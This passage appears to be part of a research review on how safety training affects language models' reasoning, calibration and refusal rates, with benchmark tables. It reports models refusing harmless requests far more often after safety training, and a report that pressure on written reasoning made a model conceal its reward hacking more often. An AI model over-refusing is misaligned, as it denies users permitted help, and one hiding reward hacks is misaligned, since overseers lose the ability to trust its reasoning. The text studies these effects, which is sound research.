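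More training on agent tasks may not be enough. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) argues, with theory and experiments, that the relationship between a task and how to complete it safely can be more complex than the relationship between a task and how to complete it at all. An agent can therefore learn to complete unfamiliar tasks without learning to complete them safely. For example, an agent can use the same command every time it deletes a folder, but whether deletion is safe depends on what the folder contains and who else uses it.

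Some safety does transfer between tools. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defences using 55 file-system tasks and tested them in eight other environments, including a database, a shopping site and a code repository. Attacks on the undefended agents succeeded 41 to 63 per cent of the time, depending on the model. One existing defence cut this to 16 to 34 per cent, and the paper's own method did better in nearly every case. The safety gains in Plaut's experiments also carried over to new tasks, but only within one benchmark.

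## Abilities outside the usual tests

A safety objective can also weaken a model on ordinary inputs, in abilities the developer did not think to test. Even a small weight on the safety loss can change these abilities far more than the primary loss. Researchers have measured several such declines, but few of their experiments isolate the effect of the safety objective.

### Reasoning

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models that receive safety training as a separate last stage. Their main model was s1.1-32B, a Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal, a dataset with a short, fixed thought before each refusal, or SafeChain, which has long reasoning. The table gives, in per cent, accuracy on three reasoning tests and the share of 1,000 harmful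 questions that led to harmful answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than Qwen had been before its reasoning training. The 7-point loss with SafeChain is less certain. Almost half of it comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems, of which the model solved 9 instead of 12. The drop on MATH-500 is better evidence because the model solved 21 fewer of the 500 problems, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors even without pairing the results by problem.

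The safety gain that accompanied this loss varied. On LIMO-32B, another reasoning model, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy from 49.5 to 41.4 per cent, while the share of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. On a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it lowered GPQA accuracy by only 1 point. SafeChain's text came from a larger DeepSeek model, so Huang and colleagues suggest that safety data do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing. But the share of harmful answers from the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent, a smaller drop than on s1.1-32B.

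Huang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff seems unavoidable, which goes beyond their evidence because they used supervised fine-tuning on safety data alone, with nothing to preserve reasoning. Training on 1,000 neutral examples with thoughts as short as those in DirectRefusal would show how much of the loss in reasoning ability comes from learning to refuse and how much comes from learning to cut reasoning short.

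#### Safety data in the model's own words

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, from February 2026, tests the idea about resemblance directly. Before safety training, the model rewrites the reasoning and answer in each safety example in its own words. The researchers keep the original text if the rewrite is longer than 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it. The table gives average accuracy on four reasoning tests for s1.1-7B, which scored 57.8 per cent before safety training.

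| Safety dataset | Original wording | Rewritten | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% |

The examples teach roughly the same safety lesson before and after rewriting, so most of the loss with DirectRefusal and R1-ACT seems to come from how the examples were written. Rewriting helped little with STAR-1. Even the best result is 9 points below the original model. Rewriting DirectRefusal also lowered the share of safe answers on three tests from 99.5 to 96.3 per cent.

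Reasoning got worse as the researchers added more safety examples in the original wording, yet ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. A developer who uses 1,000 may therefore be weakening the model's reasoning more than necessary.

One of the four tests, a harder version of MMLU called MMLU-Pro, may partly measure brevity. The reasoning model s1.1-7B scored 28.7 per cent on it before any safety training, compared with 57.4 per cent for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The evaluation allowed 5,000 tokens for thinking and answering together, so s1.1-7B may often have run out of tokens before finishing.

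#### Rewards for safe reasoning

The most recent of these remedies, *SAVeR²*, from November 2026, uses reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful requests and reasoning problems. For harmful requests, a grader model gives separate rewards for assessing the danger in the reasoning, keeping the whole response free of harmful content, giving an answer that agrees with the reasoning, and offering safe advice. For mathematics and code, a program checks the answer.

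When the safety gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient, *SAVeR²* removes the conflicting part, as PCGrad does. Unlike OGPSA, it leaves the safety gradient unchanged when the two agree, so the model keeps any improvement in reasoning from the safety step. However, it computes the reasoning gradient only from the reasoning problems that conflict least with safety. This preserves more of the safety update but leaves out the problems that most need protection.

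Average safety scores rose by at least 28 points on distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Average scores on five capability tests hardly changed, going from 45.9 to 47.4 for the 1.5B model, from 65.5 to 64.8 for the 7B and from 73.4 to 73.8 for the 14B. Some individual scores fell further. The 7B model fell from 39.8 to 33.7 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and the 14B model fell from 67.7 to 64.6 on MMLU. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on MMLU. If these are scores on the whole of MMLU, both MMLU drops are too large to be chance.

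The models in these comparisons were also trained on reasoning problems, which could offset a loss caused by the safety rewards. Isolating the effect of those rewards requires a control model trained on the same problems without them. The evidence that the projection helps is also weak. Training the 7B model without it lowered accuracy from 93.1 to 90.6 per cent on MATH-500 and from 33.7 to 32.5 per cent on LiveCodeBench, and chance could explain either difference.

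### Reading, translation and weight averaging

InstructGPT lost the most in reading comprehension and translation, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered part of the loss by training on pretraining text as well. Lin and colleagues studied a cheaper remedy in 2023, which is to average the weights of the model before and after preference training:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

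Moving a model's parameters part of the way back to their values before preference training takes no further training. It might work for the same reason that a small weight on the safety objective appears to do no harm. If preference training has reached a minimum of its own loss, moving back a tenth of the way gives up only about 1 per cent of the improvement in that loss, but it can recover about 10 per cent of the decline in an ability that wasn't trained.

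In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) note that Lin and colleagues measured the loss of ability only by accuracy and by how well the model predicted held-out text. Hu and colleagues tested weight averaging more widely, mostly with a variant that follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. For Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, the best mixture beat the fully trained model by more than 4 points on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA, a mixture of Llama 3.1 8B models with $\lambda = 0.7$ scored 33.0 per cent, compared with 31.5 before training and 29.1 after it.

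Picking the best of many mixtures overstates the gain on new questions, although Hu and colleagues report that $\lambda = 0.5$ works well across benchmarks. Averaging also undoes some of the safety training. Toxicity increased as the mixture moved towards the original model, so a fair comparison would hold safety constant. The two models also differ by everything done after pretraining, so the results can't isolate the effect of the safety objective.

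### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\, \big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

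where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$. A model that is always 90 per cent confident and right 45 per cent of the time has an error of 0.45. The studies below take confidence from the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. A model's statements in words about how sure it is could behave differently.

Hu and colleagues compared models before and after all their post-training on MMLU-Pro.

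| Model | Accuracy before / after (%) | Calibration error before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2 / 14.2 | 0.07 / 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 / 29.8 | 0.02 / 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4 / 39.8 | 0.02 / 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4 / 47.8 | 0.04 / 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7 / 28.1 | 0.06 / 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1 / 32.8 | 0.04 / 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6 / 43.1 | 0.06 / 0.45 |

Accuracy changed by 3 points at most, but the calibration error grew at least fivefold because the models became overconfident. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40 per cent to over 90. A developer who reported only accuracy would have missed the worse calibration. Averaging weights restored much of the calibration and some of the variety in the models' answers.

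#### Why preference training inflates confidence

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that preference training teaches a model to put nearly all its probability on one answer, and that this habit carries over to multiple-choice questions. The mathematics of DPO shows how it can happen. Suppose answer A beats answer B in 70 per cent of comparisons, and the reference model gives them equal probability. DPO's loss is then lowest when

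$$\sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}\right) = 0.7, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.98 per cent of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. Supervised training on the winning answers would end at 70 per cent.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, using the same data for each. Supervised training gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO ($\beta$ = 0.05) and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. In the DPO pairs, the rejected answer was a random wrong label or, for mathematics and trivia questions, an empty string. The two answers in real preference pairs are usually more alike, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

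Xiao and colleagues measured calibration errors between 14 and 20 per cent in four models that had undergone DPO or reinforcement learning. Further fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions reduced the errors to between 2 and 7 per cent and raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Calibration also improved on a science test from a different source. Better calibration therefore did not require lower accuracy in these models. Temperature scaling, a simpler fix that divides the scores behind the probabilities by a constant, cut the errors to between 6 and 11 per cent without changing any model's answers.

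Xiao and colleagues call the problem universal, but left out Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent in their tests. Hu and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.32 for the preference-trained version of that model on GPQA, so how well calibrated it appears depends on the test. None of these experiments adds or removes a safety objective. A low $\beta$ is enough to cause overconfidence, so the safety objective may contribute little. Training with and without it at the same $\beta$ would settle the question.

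### Over-refusal

A model can keep its capability scores while refusing more harmless requests, as the results for NSPO showed. *SAVeR²* gives recent figures for methods that make reasoning models safer. The table covers models with about 7 billion parameters. Its middle column averages results on three sets of harmless requests, and its last column averages results on two safety tests.

| Training | Harmless requests refused (%) | Safety score (%) |
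|---|---|---|
| None added | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0 | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0 | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7 | 97.1 |
| *SAVeR²*, without harmless requests in training | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| *SAVeR²*, with harmless requests in training | 22.3 | 96.1 |

Every method that brought the safety score above 90 made the model refuse harmless requests far more often. The paper describes the over-refusal from its own method as minimal, which is fair compared with other methods that are about as safe, but the model still refuses harmless requests almost five times as often as the original did.

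The paper's claims also seem to be based on two different models. In the main results, the 7B model's safety scores are identical to those of the version trained without harmless requests. If the capability scores come from the same version, the model that kept its reasoning ability refused nearly half of the harmless requests.

The reward for safe advice has a similar aim to OpenAI's safe-completion training. For each dangerous request, the grader receives a list of useful and harmless suggestions and rewards refusals that include them. The version that refused 47.7 per cent of harmless requests also had this reward. The reward can make refusals more useful, but it applies only to dangerous requests, so it does not teach the model which requests are harmless.

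A more direct way to reduce refusals was to add harmless requests to the training data. The grader rewarded the model for reasoning that the request was harmless and then answering it well. Refusals more than halved, but the safety score fell by 3 points. The model did worst on requests from FalseReject, still refusing 39 per cent of them, although the harmless requests it trained on came from the same source.

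Here the safety objective very probably caused the tenfold rise in refusals, although there was no perfect control. The other data in the mixture were mathematics, code and general questions, which are unlikely to have had that effect.

### How the choice of test decides the verdict

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built a model whose degree of alignment a user can adjust after training. They added a copy of its bottom layer and trained only that copy with DPO, on data that reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together. The finished model scores each possible next token with and without the extra layer, then blends the two sets of scores with a weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the DPO training has no effect, at 1 it has its normal effect, and at 2 the blend approximates training with half the original $\beta$. The table gives results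 for these three values.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.4 / 58.4 / 61.1 | 54.3 / 56.9 / 61.1 |
| MMLU | 71.4 / 70.4 / 69.3 | 59.8 / 59.9 / 60.0 |
| CMMLU, academic subjects in Chinese | 81.8 / 81.3 / 80.5 | 47.6 / 47.9 / 48.0 |
| GSM8K | 82.2 / 72.7 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 60.7 / 54.7 |

A developer who tested Qwen only on TruthfulQA would report that stronger alignment helped. One who used only MMLU would report a loss of 2 points, which many researchers would call small, and one who used only GSM8K would report a severe loss of 17. Zhu and colleagues describe the overall decline in reasoning as slight, which is wrong for Qwen's mathematics. The loss on GSM8K grew by 3.5 to 5 points with each increase of 0.5 in $\lambda$, so it was roughly proportional to $\lambda$, as expected for an ability that training ignores.

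The effect also depends on the model. At $\lambda = 1$, Llama improved on all four tests, while Qwen lost 9.5 points on GSM8K. Someone who tested only Llama could have reported that adding the safety objective improves performance.

Qwen also got worse at answering follow-up questions. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, its score for the follow-up question fell from 7.01 to 5.58 between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 2$, while its score for the first question rose from 7.43 to 8.51. In one conversation, the model solved a puzzle about parked cars, but when the user then asked for the car colours in order from last to first, it ranked colours by their general popularity.

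Zhu and colleagues blame the DPO data, which contain only single questions and answers. But ordinary DPO on the same data raised the follow-up score to 7.80, so the extra-layer design must be at least partly responsible. Their GSM8K scores also come from that design and may overstate how much ordinary DPO would lower performance. Because the data mix three goals, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of harmlessness.

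### When the safety score misleads

A claim that a model became safer without losing other abilities also requires evidence that it became safer, and that can depend on the test. After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B gave safe answers 98.4 per cent of the time on three safety tests. But 40 per cent of its answers were harmful on BeaverTails, a fourth set of harmful questions with a different judge. DirectRefusal did well on all four tests.

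Judging only the final answer can also hide a decline in the safety of a model's reasoning. In *SAVeR²*'s comparisons, ordinary PPO with a single safety reward raised the 14B model's share of safe answers on one benchmark from 85.1 to 98.3 per cent, but its score for safe reasoning on the same benchmark fell from 38.4 to 12.3 per cent.

Some questions in a safety test may not be dangerous. Huang and colleagues' example of a harmful question asks for a Spanish swear word, which any good dictionary would give. After SafeChain training, their model still tried to answer but got the word wrong, possibly because its reasoning had deteriorated. A safety score can therefore rise merely because a model has become less capable, and so less able to give harmful help.

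The score can also improve because a model reveals less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking (gaming the training reward) became 61 per cent less frequent, while the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

### Tests for a claim of no cost

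No set of tests can cover every ability, but a developer who claims that a safety objective cost nothing should at least test the abilities that similar training has damaged before. The comparison should be with a model trained in the same way without the safety objective, and the developer should set the largest acceptable loss for each test in advance. Besides checks for rare outputs and unfamiliar inputs, a reasonable minimum would be:

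- Multi-step reasoning, reported separately from academic knowledge, since Qwen's MMLU score barely reflected its loss in mathematics. The test needs far more than AIME's 30 problems, and a token limit that lets the model finish.
- Reading comprehension and translation, where InstructGPT had its largest losses. Most safety data look nothing like these tasks, so they also show whether the damage spreads.
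- Calibration error on the multiple-choice tests that the developer already runs. This needs only the probabilities of the answer options, and those changed far more than accuracy did.
- Harmless requests that look dangerous. If 10 per cent of outcomes differ between the two models, ruling out a 2-point rise in refusals takes about 1,500 requests.
- Conversations with follow-up questions that depend on earlier answers, because most preference pairs and benchmarks contain only one exchange.
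- At least two safety tests that played no part in training, with different judges, because one test can miss what another finds. For a reasoning model, the judges should grade the reasoning as well as the answer.
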